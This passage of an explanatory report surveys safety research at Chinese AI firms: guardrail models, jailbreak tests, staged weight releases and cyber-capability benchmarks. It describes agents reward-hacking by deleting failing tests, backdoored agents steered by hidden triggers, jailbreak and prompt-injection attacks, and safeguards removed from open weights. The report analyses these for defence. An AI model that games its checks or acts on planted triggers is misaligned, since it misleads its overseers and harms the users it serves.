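The probe also cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts against Gemma 2 from more than half to about 2%. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 on deliberately harmful text only slightly weakened the probe, which still caught about 90% of prefill attacks. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length, because the software reused calculations the model had already made. A separate guardrail model took nearly half a second to read a 10,000-token answer.

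The evidence has some gaps. The attacks in the main experiments target the model, not the probe, so an attacker who designs text to fool the probe might do better. A few harmful words can also reach the user before the next check. The researchers tested models from Meta, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and others, but none of ByteDance's own, and the 2023 unlearning paper also used Meta's models. Both papers are useful to the field, but neither provides evidence about how safe Doubao is.

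Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can delete the checks. They also suggest a use in agents, where the software could insert the marker just before an action such as sending a payment.

### Seed's Alignment & Preparedness department

Agents are a main concern of Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, a department that Seed set up in October 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports that Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. It includes the Responsible AI team and some staff from the Chat team. Safety researchers therefore now report to the person in charge of building the models. That could give them influence over training from the start, but it also means that the executive who hears their objections is responsible for releasing the models.

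The department's staff will write specifications for how models should behave, develop safety tests, carry out alignment training, build protective systems and monitor risks after release. They are to keep agents within the limits users have authorised and reduce the risk that a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Seed advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The recruitment notice listed automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools for monitoring and explaining what a model does, and test environments for agents. In it, ByteDance promised the team computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build frontier models. Keeping that promise would be significant because experiments on large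 models need a lot of computing power. But press reports give no figure for the computing budget or the number of staff transferring, so outsiders can't yet check whether ByteDance is keeping it.

The claim that this is the first such department in China comes from The Paper, a state-backed Shanghai newspaper that broke the story from an internal ByteDance email. According to the version that 杨 (2026) relays in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*, other Chinese model developers had mostly handled safety and alignment within their general compliance systems. The claim covers only standalone departments inside frontier laboratories, and other companies had people working on safety without one. No named source supports the claim, and it makes ByteDance look good, so someone who has looked at the other companies' organisation charts needs to confirm it.

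ByteDance has a separate company-wide AI data and safety department, which the press reported in August 2026. According to TechNode, its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department grew out of a global data team from 2023, and it reportedly finds, generates, cleans and grades the data that ByteDance uses to train its models. Most of this work is data production, though clean data can make a model safer.

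### Alibaba's safety report

Alibaba has disclosed more about its routine safety work than most Chinese companies. In April 2025, Alibaba and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, published a report on large models. One of its seven parts covers safety and governance, and *AI Safety in China #20* summarises that part.

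Alibaba fine-tunes its models on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse ones, choosing data to fit Chinese regulations and culture. Before release, its testers attack the models on a platform called Moyu, which imitates real use. They also have a tool called RedChain that automatically generates attacks in several languages, with images as well as text, and over several turns of conversation.

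Once a model is in use, Alibaba's system responds to common questions with approved answers where it has them. Otherwise it checks both the user's question and the model's reply for harmful or non-compliant content. To check questions, Alibaba adapted Prompt Guard, Meta's open tool for detecting attacks, and says that its version raises fewer false alarms. The report also argues that licences for open AI models may need stricter limits on use than those for ordinary open-source software.

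Concordia AI welcomed Alibaba's report as unusually open for a major Chinese developer and noted that its techniques closely resemble those of Western companies. It also found that Alibaba's measures mostly serve compliance with Chinese rules and that the report doesn't discuss catastrophic risks. For example, a library of approved answers makes a chatbot predictable on sensitive questions but has almost no bearing on whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

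### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's most substantial published safety research is Qwen3Guard, a family of guardrail models that covers 119 languages and dialects. The company's model-building team, Qwen (2025), released the models in three sizes, with 0.6 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

Earlier guardrails usually sorted text into "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen3Guard adds "controversial" for material that some services would allow and others would block. An operator can run it in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through. Few of the training examples had this label, so the researchers used pairs of models to assign it. They trained two models on one half of the data, giving them different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one became stricter than the other. Both models then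 classified the other half, and the researchers labelled an example controversial if their results differed. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

Qwen3Guard also sorts unsafe text into categories, including violence (which covers instructions for making weapons), non-violent crime such as hacking, sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, copyright and politically sensitive topics. A further label for jailbreak attempts applies only to users' requests. No category covers deception by a model or loss of human control, both of which are hard to recognise in a single message.

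One version of Qwen3Guard reads a whole request or answer before classifying it. Qwen3Guard-Stream has an additional component that classifies each token as the chatbot generates it, so a service can cut off an answer before it is finished. Qwen says that this reduces accuracy only modestly. Qwen3Guard-Stream addresses the same problem as Any-Depth Alignment, but uses a separate model instead of the chatbot's own hidden state.

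Qwen reports its test results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so a guardrail with 80% precision and 90% recall would score about 85%.

The largest Qwen3Guard model averaged 90.0 on seven English sets of user requests, compared with 87.0 for the best rival. That average uses whichever of Qwen3Guard's modes, strict or loose, scored better on each test, while the rivals had only one mode. With a single mode throughout, Qwen3Guard would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the best rival. An operator could benefit from choosing the mode that suits its own rules, but the 90.0 figure overstates how well either mode works alone. The result on models' answers is stronger, since strict mode alone would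 average 83.6, compared with 79.9 for the best rival.

Much of Qwen3Guard's lead in Chinese comes from political content. Qwen built its own test of politically sensitive requests and answers. On the requests, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 in strict mode, compared with 48.3 for the best rival and 19.8 for Meta's Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard led the best rival by almost 17 points across all three Chinese tests of requests, but would lead by about five without the political test.

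The foreign guardrails may not treat such material as harmful. Qwen defines the category as deliberately spreading demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, which resembles a rule against disinformation. Whether the model follows that definition depends on the examples in the test, which Qwen describes as in-house. If those examples include accurate statements that the authorities dislike, a high score would measure censorship as much as accuracy.

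Qwen3Guard can also help train other models. The team used it to supply the reward in reinforcement learning for Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot. When the reward depended only on safety, the chatbot learned to refuse 96.6% of requests. The researchers then added a helpfulness score from another model. An unsafe response could now score no more than −10 and a refusal no more than −5, while every other response received its helpfulness score. With this reward, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, and refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. The chatbot had apparently learned to answer dangerous requests harmlessly.

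Those percentages come from WildGuard, an outside guardrail that the team used to avoid evaluating Qwen3Guard's work with Qwen3Guard itself. When a larger Qwen model classified the answers instead, the safe share rose from 47.5% to only 86.5%. Both methods showed a big improvement but gave different estimates of how many unsafe answers remained. The chatbot also lost some ability, with its score on a difficult science test falling from 55.9 to 51.2 in the mode in which it reasons before answering.

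Outside tests in 2026 had mixed results. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.86 for the largest Qwen3Guard model on requests in a standard test set, almost exactly Qwen's own figure. This agreement is reassuring because the paper comes from the developers of a competing guardrail. The same Qwen3Guard model detected 83% of English prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model.

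*TRACE* (2026) looks at the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 82 to 84 on final answers but only about 72 on the reasoning. When attackers had encoded their requests, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet, the two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard correctly flagged none of the examples of unsafe reasoning. Qwen had presented the ability to check reasoning as a particular strength of Qwen3Guard, which did beat earlier guardrails on Qwen's own test.

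### Ant Group

Ant Group is better known for security tests and standards than for papers on frontier safety. In 2023 it claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. The claim is still unverified, but the share matched the top of a range then under discussion in China. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists several prominent people, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who wanted companies to devote at least 10% to 20% of their staff or funding to AI safety.

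Ant produced the 2024 international standard for testing language models' security with help from other companies. Staff from Baidu and Tencent, and from Western companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, helped to write or review that standard and a companion one for generative AI applications. The companion standard has five tests for "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system has more power to act than its task requires.

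More recent work includes a security framework for agents by Ant and Tsinghua, and a March 2025 paper by Ant and Renmin University on aligning a model with each user's preferences instead of one average set. The paper is alignment research, but it has as much to do with making a product pleasant to use as with preventing harm.

### Tencent, Baidu and Huawei

Tencent's safety research comes from several parts of the company. Keen Security Lab, which attacked Tesla's Autopilot, and WeChat AI, which studied backdoors in agents, both looked for ways an outsider could take control of a system. Tencent's policy writing is closer to frontier safety. The value alignment chapter of its January 2024 report discussed OpenAI's investment in controlling AI systems more capable than people, and research on how humans could supervise such systems. The report shows that people at Tencent were following these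 subjects, but is not evidence that the company was running experiments on them.

Baidu's published work focuses more on complying with regulations. Its security team's April 2024 article presented red-teaming mainly as a way to find content that breaks Chinese rules. The article also covered defences against jailbreaks and described how OpenAI's testers had tested GPT-4 for misalignment, disinformation and help with biological weapons. It gives no sign that Baidu's engineers had run such tests for severe risks on Ernie.

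Huawei's best-known recent result, also about content, is DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained using 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Huawei called the model nearly 100% successful at blocking common kinds of harmful content, in which Huawei included politically sensitive speech. Huawei said the success rate dropped to 40% when users disguised their requests, for instance as role-play. The lower figure is more informative because people who want forbidden content soon learn to disguise their requests.

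The table classifies each company by the main emphasis of its published work, though most of them do some work of every kind.

| Company | Team | Main topics | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Responsible AI, moving into Seed's Alignment & Preparedness department | Unlearning, watermarking, stopping harmful answers, agents | Frontier AI safety |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Guardrail models, red-teaming, content screening | Content safety |
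| Ant Group | Large-model and security staff | Security standards, agents, personal preferences | System security |
| Tencent | WeChat AI, Keen Security Lab | Backdoors, attacks on AI systems | System security |
| Baidu | Security team | Red-teaming, moderation | Content safety |
| Huawei | Joint project with Zhejiang University | Retraining an open-weight model to block harmful content | Content safety |

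## What safety research do the model start-ups do?

The model start-ups publish fewer separate safety papers than ByteDance or Alibaba. Outsiders learn about their safety work mostly from technical reports on how they built a model, model cards (the short descriptions that accompany a model's files) and their decisions about when to release each model. A technical report may include a few paragraphs on safety and dozens of pages on training methods and test scores.

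Safety researchers are hard to pick out in the author lists of such reports. Zhipu's February 2026 report on GLM-5 has more than 180 authors. Huang Minlie, the Tsinghua professor whose safety research put his group on Concordia AI's list, is fifth from last, according to the citation in Zhipu's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026). Concordia AI's anchor-author rule covers only the last two or three names, so it would miss him here, along with any engineer in the middle of the author list who spent the year on safety.

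### Zhipu's early alignment work

Zhipu, which grew out of a Tsinghua research group and uses the name Z.ai abroad, published one of its early alignment methods as a separate paper. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou et al., 2024) describes how the company used RLHF on its ChatGLM chatbots. Zhipu trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then trained the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

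Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, so a chatbot can raise its score by padding. Hou and colleagues therefore balanced the training pairs by length, so that the longer answer was not usually the better one. On Chinese tasks, the finished chatbot had on average 15% more wins against the version without this training. The work made the chatbot more useful to customers but is only loosely related to severe risks.

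Zhipu also talked about "superalignment", OpenAI's term for keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. The ChatGLM method doesn't address that problem, because it works only if people can tell which of two answers is better.

### The hacking ability of GLM-5.3

Zhipu's best-known safety decision concerned GLM-5.3, a model for programming and running agents, which it launched on 14 August 2026. The company kept the base model of the earlier GLM-5.2 and extended the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for completing them. GLM-5.3 became much better at both programming and attacking software.

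The table gives the results that Zhipu published, with those for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude that only vetted organisations can use.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
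| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Press reports concentrated on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 slightly outscored Mythos 5. But as the Italian IT firm noze explains in *GLM-5.3* (2026), the task in CyberGym is to write an input that triggers a known flaw, which is easier than finding a new one. The result also depends on how much the tester tells the model about the flaw. In the benchmark's original paper, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded 3% of the time with the least information and 17% with the most. Zhipu's notes on its own test don't state how much information the model received.

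The tests of attack-writing matter more for safety. In these, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 but far ahead of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Its score measures how many of 16 steps towards full control of the program a model achieves, so GLM-5.3's 54.4% doesn't mean that it took over the browser in half its attempts. Zhipu partly calculated the ExploitGym times from each model's usual output speed. Neither caveat changes the comparison with GLM-5.2, which completed fewer than a third as many attacks as GLM-5.3.

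Zhipu writes in the model card that this ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that the company deliberately had GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers an explanation that fits both accounts: Zhipu rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the related skill of exploiting them grew more than the designers had intended. A company that trains a model to find flaws should probably expect it to get somewhat better at exploiting them too, because showing that a flaw is real is the first step towards using it.

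### The staged release

Zhipu called its response a staged approach. In the launch post, which Interconnects quotes in *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company set out three steps:

1. Selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings.
2. Zhipu would then widen access, including access through its programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.
3. It would publish the complete weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and preparations. It expected this to take about two weeks.

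Subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan, which cost as little as $18 a month, could use GLM-5.3 on the day of the launch. The company told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that it would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, so "partners first" seems to describe only those functions. How well this worked depended on whether Zhipu's software could distinguish security functions from ordinary programming tasks, which can be hard because fixing a flaw often begins with reproducing it.

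Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying a release of weights. He saw it as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models. Delaying the weights was probably less new than publicly citing safety as the reason. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That 11-day gap is only three days shorter than Zhipu's.

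Two weeks is also short by American standards. Interconnects estimates that Zhipu usually releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, and that Chinese companies use the time saved to keep improving their models. If so, the delay took up significant time that Zhipu could have spent improving its model. Two weeks was still little time to find a serious problem, retrain the model and test it again.

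Zhipu met its deadline for releasing the GLM-5.3 weights, whichever of the two reported dates is right. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) cites the US standards agency NIST, which says the weights became available two weeks after the launch, or about 28 August. noze's September article on *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August. The difference may arise because a developer can create an online folder for a model before opening it to the public.

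What the company learned in those two weeks is much less clear. The model card has results for 16 benchmarks. Three measure hacking ability, and the other 13 measure programming, office work, research and similar skills. None measures how often GLM-5.3 refuses a malicious request, how easily a jailbreak defeats its training, or whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The card also contains no findings from the security partners, and the technical report it lists for citation is the one for GLM-5, which came out six months before the launch.

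Zhipu's notes describe its capability tests in detail, including the number of tasks, the software that ran the model, the time limits and the websites the model could reach. Other researchers can repeat or dispute these tests, but not the safety evaluation that justified the delay. The card gives a good deal of information about how dangerous GLM-5.3 might be, but almost none about how well Zhipu had limited the danger.

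On 18 August, Zhipu's public register listed 2,436 flaws that its models had helped to find in open-source software, including 1,097 that it rated critical or high. Only 53 entries were public, because researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the software's maintainers have had time to fix it. Zhipu presented the total as the work of its GLM models, but noze found that outside organisations had submitted many of the entries. One security company, Clouditera, accounted for 56% and a Tsinghua laboratory for another 13%. The total therefore reflects the combined work of people and models, and doesn't show what GLM-5.3 could do alone.

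### Why safeguards don't travel with the weights

Zhipu described three safeguards for GLM-5.3. They work at different points between a user's request and the answer.

- **Request screening:** A classifier reads the request and looks for signs of malicious use.
- **Monitoring:** Another system watches the model as it works. It reads the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought.
- **Refusal training:** During training, the model learns to reject malicious tasks.

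Zhipu said that it had designed the safeguards to allow bug fixing, teaching and authorised security tests. Safeguards can do harm by being too strict or too loose. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an OpenAI agent in the summer of 2026, it turned to GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American models had blocked its requests. But one Hugging Face user, GrizzlyBear5678, complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that GLM-5.3 was too restrictive. A single anonymous complaint is little evidence of the error rate, which Zhipu's card doesn't give.

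The classifier and the monitor run on Zhipu's servers. A request to the company's chatbot passes through both, and Zhipu can update them or close an account. Someone who downloads the weights gets neither, so their requests go straight to the model unless they install a classifier themselves. Zhipu can't see those conversations or withdraw the files. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, no laboratory can enforce a guardrail once the weights have been downloaded.

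Refusal training remains in a model when its parameters are released, because it changes the parameters themselves. But anyone who has the parameters can change them again, for example by training the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In the autumn of 2026, Hugging Face listed three retrained versions of GLM-5.3 and 37 compressed ones. These show how quickly other people begin to alter an open-weight model, though not necessarily to remove refusals. Each altered version may behave differently from the one Zhipu tested.

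Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. It kept one legal control, a licence term that requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Zhipu security review if they offer the model to customers as a service. This may influence how a few very large cloud companies host GLM-5.3, but it has no effect on smaller companies or on criminals who run the model on rented servers.

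Even that condition did not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the main one. Users had tried Flash under the name Ox Alpha before Zhipu confirmed what it was and released the weights under a standard open licence. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the main model about 94,000 times. The staged release therefore covered only the more capable model, even though Flash was downloaded more. How much this matters depends on how good Flash is at hacking, and the published cyber scores are for the main model.

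Zhipu argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software need the same tools as large companies. It offered to scan their code for flaws under a programme called Open Source Shield. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably make attacks more common and more serious. OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but whether Brockman is right doesn't depend on his motives.

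The strength of Zhipu's argument depends partly on whether defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have it. Maintainers had two weeks between the launch and the release of the weights. Ten days before the release, almost all the flaws in Zhipu's register were still secret, so some were probably still unfixed when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for them. Interconnects concludes that safeguards like Zhipu's barely matter when the weights will be public anyway, and that governments and the software industry need to prepare together.

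### DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1

DeepSeek met the problem of missing safeguards earlier, and it published numbers that show its size. Its disclosures had started from a low point. The company's 2024 report on DeepSeek-V2 says that 300,000 of the 1.5 million examples used for fine-tuning concerned safety. It also gives the formula for the reward in the final stage of reinforcement learning:

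r = c₁R(helpful) + c₂R(safety) + c₃R(rule)

Each R is a score for the model's answer. One comes from a reward model for helpfulness, one from a reward model for safety and one from a set of fixed rules. The c values set how much each score counts, but DeepSeek did not publish them. They matter because the scores are added together, so a high helpfulness score can offset a low safety score. The reward that Alibaba later used with Qwen3Guard avoids this by capping the score of any unsafe answer. The V2 report has long tables of results for knowledge, mathematics and programming but no comparable safety tests.

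The paper on DeepSeek-R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025 was much more informative. The first version, which the company posted when it released the model in January, had no safety evaluation. The company added detail on safety in response to comments from the journal's reviewers.

DeepSeek tested R1 on six public sets of safety questions and compared it with models from other companies. It also wrote 1,120 questions of its own, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English for each of 28 kinds of harm. These fell under discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. The researchers extended the tests to 50 languages. They also combined their questions with 2,232 jailbreak instructions to see whether attackers could get around the model's training.

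DeepSeek tested the model both alone and with the "risk control system" from its own online service. That system first checks a conversation against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with instructions to decide whether the exchange is unsafe. This takes little compute because most conversations never reach the second check, but a harmful request with none of the listed words passes through.

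The researchers rated R1 alone as moderately safe, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and found it considerably safer with the filter. The filter made the most difference against jailbreak requests. R1 alone answered most of them unsafely, while the filtered service rejected nearly nine in ten. DeepSeek concluded that open-weight models face a greater risk from jailbreaks and advised anyone offering R1 as a service to add a similar filter. This advice is sound, but the people most likely to misuse a downloaded model have no reason to follow it.

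The evaluation is useful because it separates the safety of the model from the safety of the service, a difference that a single overall score would hide. However, it mostly covers harmful content and doesn't test whether R1 deceives its users or resists human control. DeepSeek may have studied such risks privately. Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the company had run internal evaluations of them. One unnamed source isn't enough to establish what DeepSeek tested or how well, and Chow notes that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such results.

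### Reward hacking by agents

In 2026 DeepSeek also worked on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Padding an answer to raise its score from a reward model is a mild example. Agents have more ways to cheat because they can act. A programming agent might delete a failing test instead of repairing the code, or look up the solution in a project's history. If training rewards the trick, the agent will use it more often and may learn that breaking rules is an acceptable way to finish a task.

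Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, devoted part of its 15 October 2026 issue to DeepSeek's method for reducing this behaviour in agents. Its editors thus treated the subject as safety research, although companies also have commercial reasons to pursue it, since customers don't want an agent that pretends to have fixed their software.

Zhipu faced the same problem when training GLM-5.3. It needed more practice tasks than its staff could write, so it had agents build many of them and, in some cases, the rewards as well. If one model writes a badly designed test, another can learn to exploit the mistake and do so thousands of times before anyone notices.

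According to DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu used a separate grader agent to reduce the risk. The grader first checked that the task was possible in the environment provided, then scored the model's attempt. Zhipu built each grader without showing it the reference solution, so that it couldn't reward answers just for looking similar. Zhipu counted a grader's verdict only if, in tests, the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected both an untouched task and an unfinished one.

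These checks catch a grader that is too strict or approves everything. They are less reliable at catching clever cheating, because an attempt can look complete and pass the grader without doing the job. Zhipu also studied its model's attempts at reward hacking and tried to prevent them, but judging how well this worked would require the rates of cheating before and after.

Cheating can distort a company's published results as well as its training. When Zhipu ran GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, it blocked nearly all websites and removed the programs' version history, which could have pointed the model to the flaw. In two other benchmarks, it removed some of the original checks against cheating, which had rejected honest solutions, and had a language model inspect the work instead. This may well have made the results more accurate, and Zhipu deserves credit for disclosing it, but it also means that the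 company changed the rules for detecting cheating in tests of its own model.

### Moonshot AI's limits on Kimi

On 24 October 2026, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and said that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. It tried to keep the model's general programming skills.

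To measure the effect, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without these measures. Both had to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% on this internal test and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, which means K3.1 Pro failed twice as often. It still did better than the previous Kimi model, so the measures slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability but did not stop it.

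The reason may be how Moonshot made the model. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes it as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with the main changes in later training. If that is right, filtering the new training data could not remove what the base had already learned about computer security. Programming skill also helps with hacking, because a model that can work out how a program manages memory can often find a way to misuse it.

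Moonshot's method has a clear advantage over the safeguards that run on Zhipu's servers because the limit is in the weights, so it applies to every downloaded copy. Someone could still train the missing skills back in, but they would need suitable data, enough computing power for a very large model, and the knowledge to use both. Removing a refusal is usually easier because the model already has the underlying ability. The limit is especially important because, TechInformed reports, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

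The company also said that, in future releases, it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is fairly loose. The frontier includes closed models such as Mythos 5, so an open-weight model could be far better at hacking than every other open model and still meet the standard. The standard also loosens over time, because each time an American company releases a stronger closed model, Moonshot can release a stronger open one. A fixed limit, such as a ban on releasing any model that can take over a fully updated browser, would not loosen in this way.

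Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. Outsiders can now test the restricted model, but they can't check the size of the reduction without the company's own test and the unrestricted version, which Moonshot has sensibly not published. A trusted outside laboratory with private access to both versions could confirm the figures without releasing anything dangerous.

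Maier considered the section on hacking unusually frank for a launch post. Most of the post was a list of test scores. The 2026 test measured what Kimi could do if it didn't refuse a harmful request. Moonshot had already published tests of whether it would refuse. In its 2025 report on Kimi K2, the company described using Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, to red-team the model alongside open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Simple encoding of harmful requests had little effect on any of the models, but attacks that approached a forbidden subject gradually, over several turns, worked better.

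### MiniMax, and how the four compare

MiniMax makes text, speech and video models, and its main safety disclosure about its language models describes part of how it trains them. In its 2025 report on MiniMax-01, the company said it scored the model's answers for correctness, truthfulness, helpfulness and harmlessness, drawing on the written principles of Constitutional AI for harmlessness. This is ordinary alignment work, similar to that of the other start-ups, and it concerns a chatbot's answers more than an agent's actions.

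| Company | Main disclosures | Tests or scores | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 launch post and model card (2026) | Hacking ability on three benchmarks | Staged release, request screening, monitoring, refusal training |
| DeepSeek | V2 report (2024), R1 paper in *Nature* (2025) | Harmful answers, 50 languages, jailbreaks with and without a filter | Safety reward model, two-step filter, work on reward hacking |
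| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 report (2025), Kimi K3.1 Pro launch post (2026) | Red-teaming, hacking ability with and without limits | Removal of cyber data from training |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 report (2025) | Harmlessness scores during training | Written principles |

DeepSeek's evaluation of R1 covers the widest range of harmful requests and is the easiest to learn from because it shows results with and without the main safeguard. Moonshot made the same kind of comparison for hacking, with one number for each version. Zhipu disclosed the most about its model's dangerous abilities and its release plan, but its model card has no equivalent figures for its safeguards.

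For an open-weight model, a test of what the model can do when it complies is in some ways more informative than a test of how often it refuses. Anyone with the weights can change the refusal rate after release, so a test of ability comes closer to measuring the worst case. Zhipu and Moonshot published such tests only for hacking. Similar tests would be needed for chemical and biological weapons, though a company might reasonably keep some of those results private.

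The technical reports list many authors but don't identify who worked on safety, so they provide no evidence of safety staffing to compare with ByteDance's job advertisements or Ant Group's claim about its ethics staff. At a start-up, the same engineer may build practice tasks and look for reward hacking, so even an honest count of safety staff would depend on how the company divided her time.

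## How do companies and universities work together?

Chinese companies have money, models and computing power, while universities have students and professors who can spend years on one subject. They work together through joint papers, companies founded from university groups, joint laboratories, research funds, shared tests and membership networks. It is easier to trace who funded the research than who influenced it, because papers usually name their funders but seldom record who proposed the subject. The researchers' earlier work sometimes gives a fairly good indication of who did.

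### Joint papers

*Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) is a well-documented collaboration between Tencent's WeChat AI and universities. Three of its six authors were at Peking University, two at Renmin University and one at WeChat AI. Both corresponding authors, who usually lead a project, were at the universities. A Tencent research grant paid for part of the work, and state research funds paid for the rest.

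The researchers wanted to know what a backdoor could do in an agent that it couldn't do in a chatbot. An agent works in steps. At each step it writes down a thought, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result. If q is the user's request, s₁ to sₙ are the agent's steps and o₁ to oₙ₋₁ are the results it reads, the probability of a whole run is:

P(run) = π(s₁ | q) × π(s₂ | q, s₁, o₁) × … × π(sₙ | q, all earlier steps and results)

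Here π is the probability the model assigns to a step. Training raises this product for the example runs in the training data, so an attacker who supplies some of the examples can interfere with any step. A chatbot that answers directly has only one step, the answer.

Yang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on data that included such examples and tested three kinds of backdoor:

- **A signal in the request:** When a user asked for sneakers, a shopping agent searched only for one brand.
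- **A signal in the results:** The agent searched normally but chose that brand whenever it appeared.
- **A hidden step:** The agent translated a text correctly but favoured one particular translation tool, whose owner could read the text.

When the attacker's examples made up about 2% of the training data, the first backdoor worked in every test and the second in 78%. Clean models showed the second behaviour less than 10% of the time. The shopping agents still completed about nine in ten purchases, so a customer might not notice anything wrong, but the goods matched the requests less well. The third backdoor also worked and is harder to spot because the final answer is correct.

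The researchers then tried a defence that looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal state. Set to raise a false alarm on 5% of clean examples, it missed between 83% and 100% of the bad ones. Four of the six authors had helped develop that defence in 2022 and were willing to publish its failure. They had been working on backdoors before agents became popular, so the Tencent grant probably extended an existing interest.

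Tencent contributed money and a researcher, but the paper shows no sign that the company provided special access to its models or large amounts of computing power. One dataset contained about 120,000 runs, too many for the researchers' computers, so they used about 4,000. They also relied on models from Meta and OpenAI rather than Tencent's Hunyuan.

Newer models than those in that study still have this weakness. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that in an agent built on a GPT model, hidden triggers persisted in 44% of attacks on planning and 78% of attacks on memory. Other researchers have proposed defences, including one in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025).

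### Tsinghua and Ant Group on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that takes instructions through messaging apps and can run commands on users' computers. It spread quickly in China in early 2026, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's vulnerability database published a warning about it on 5 February. The following month, *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) described the dangers and possible defences at five stages of the agent's work.

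| Stage | What can go wrong | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | A malicious plug-in replaces a genuine one | Inspect and digitally sign plug-ins |
| Input | A web page contains hidden instructions | Give outside text less authority than the user's instructions |
| Inference | A false rule enters the agent's long-term memory | Check new memories and keep clean copies to restore |
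| Decision | The plan drifts away from the user's request | Have a second model compare the plan with the request |
| Execution | The agent runs damaging commands | Confine the agent and ask a person before irreversible actions |

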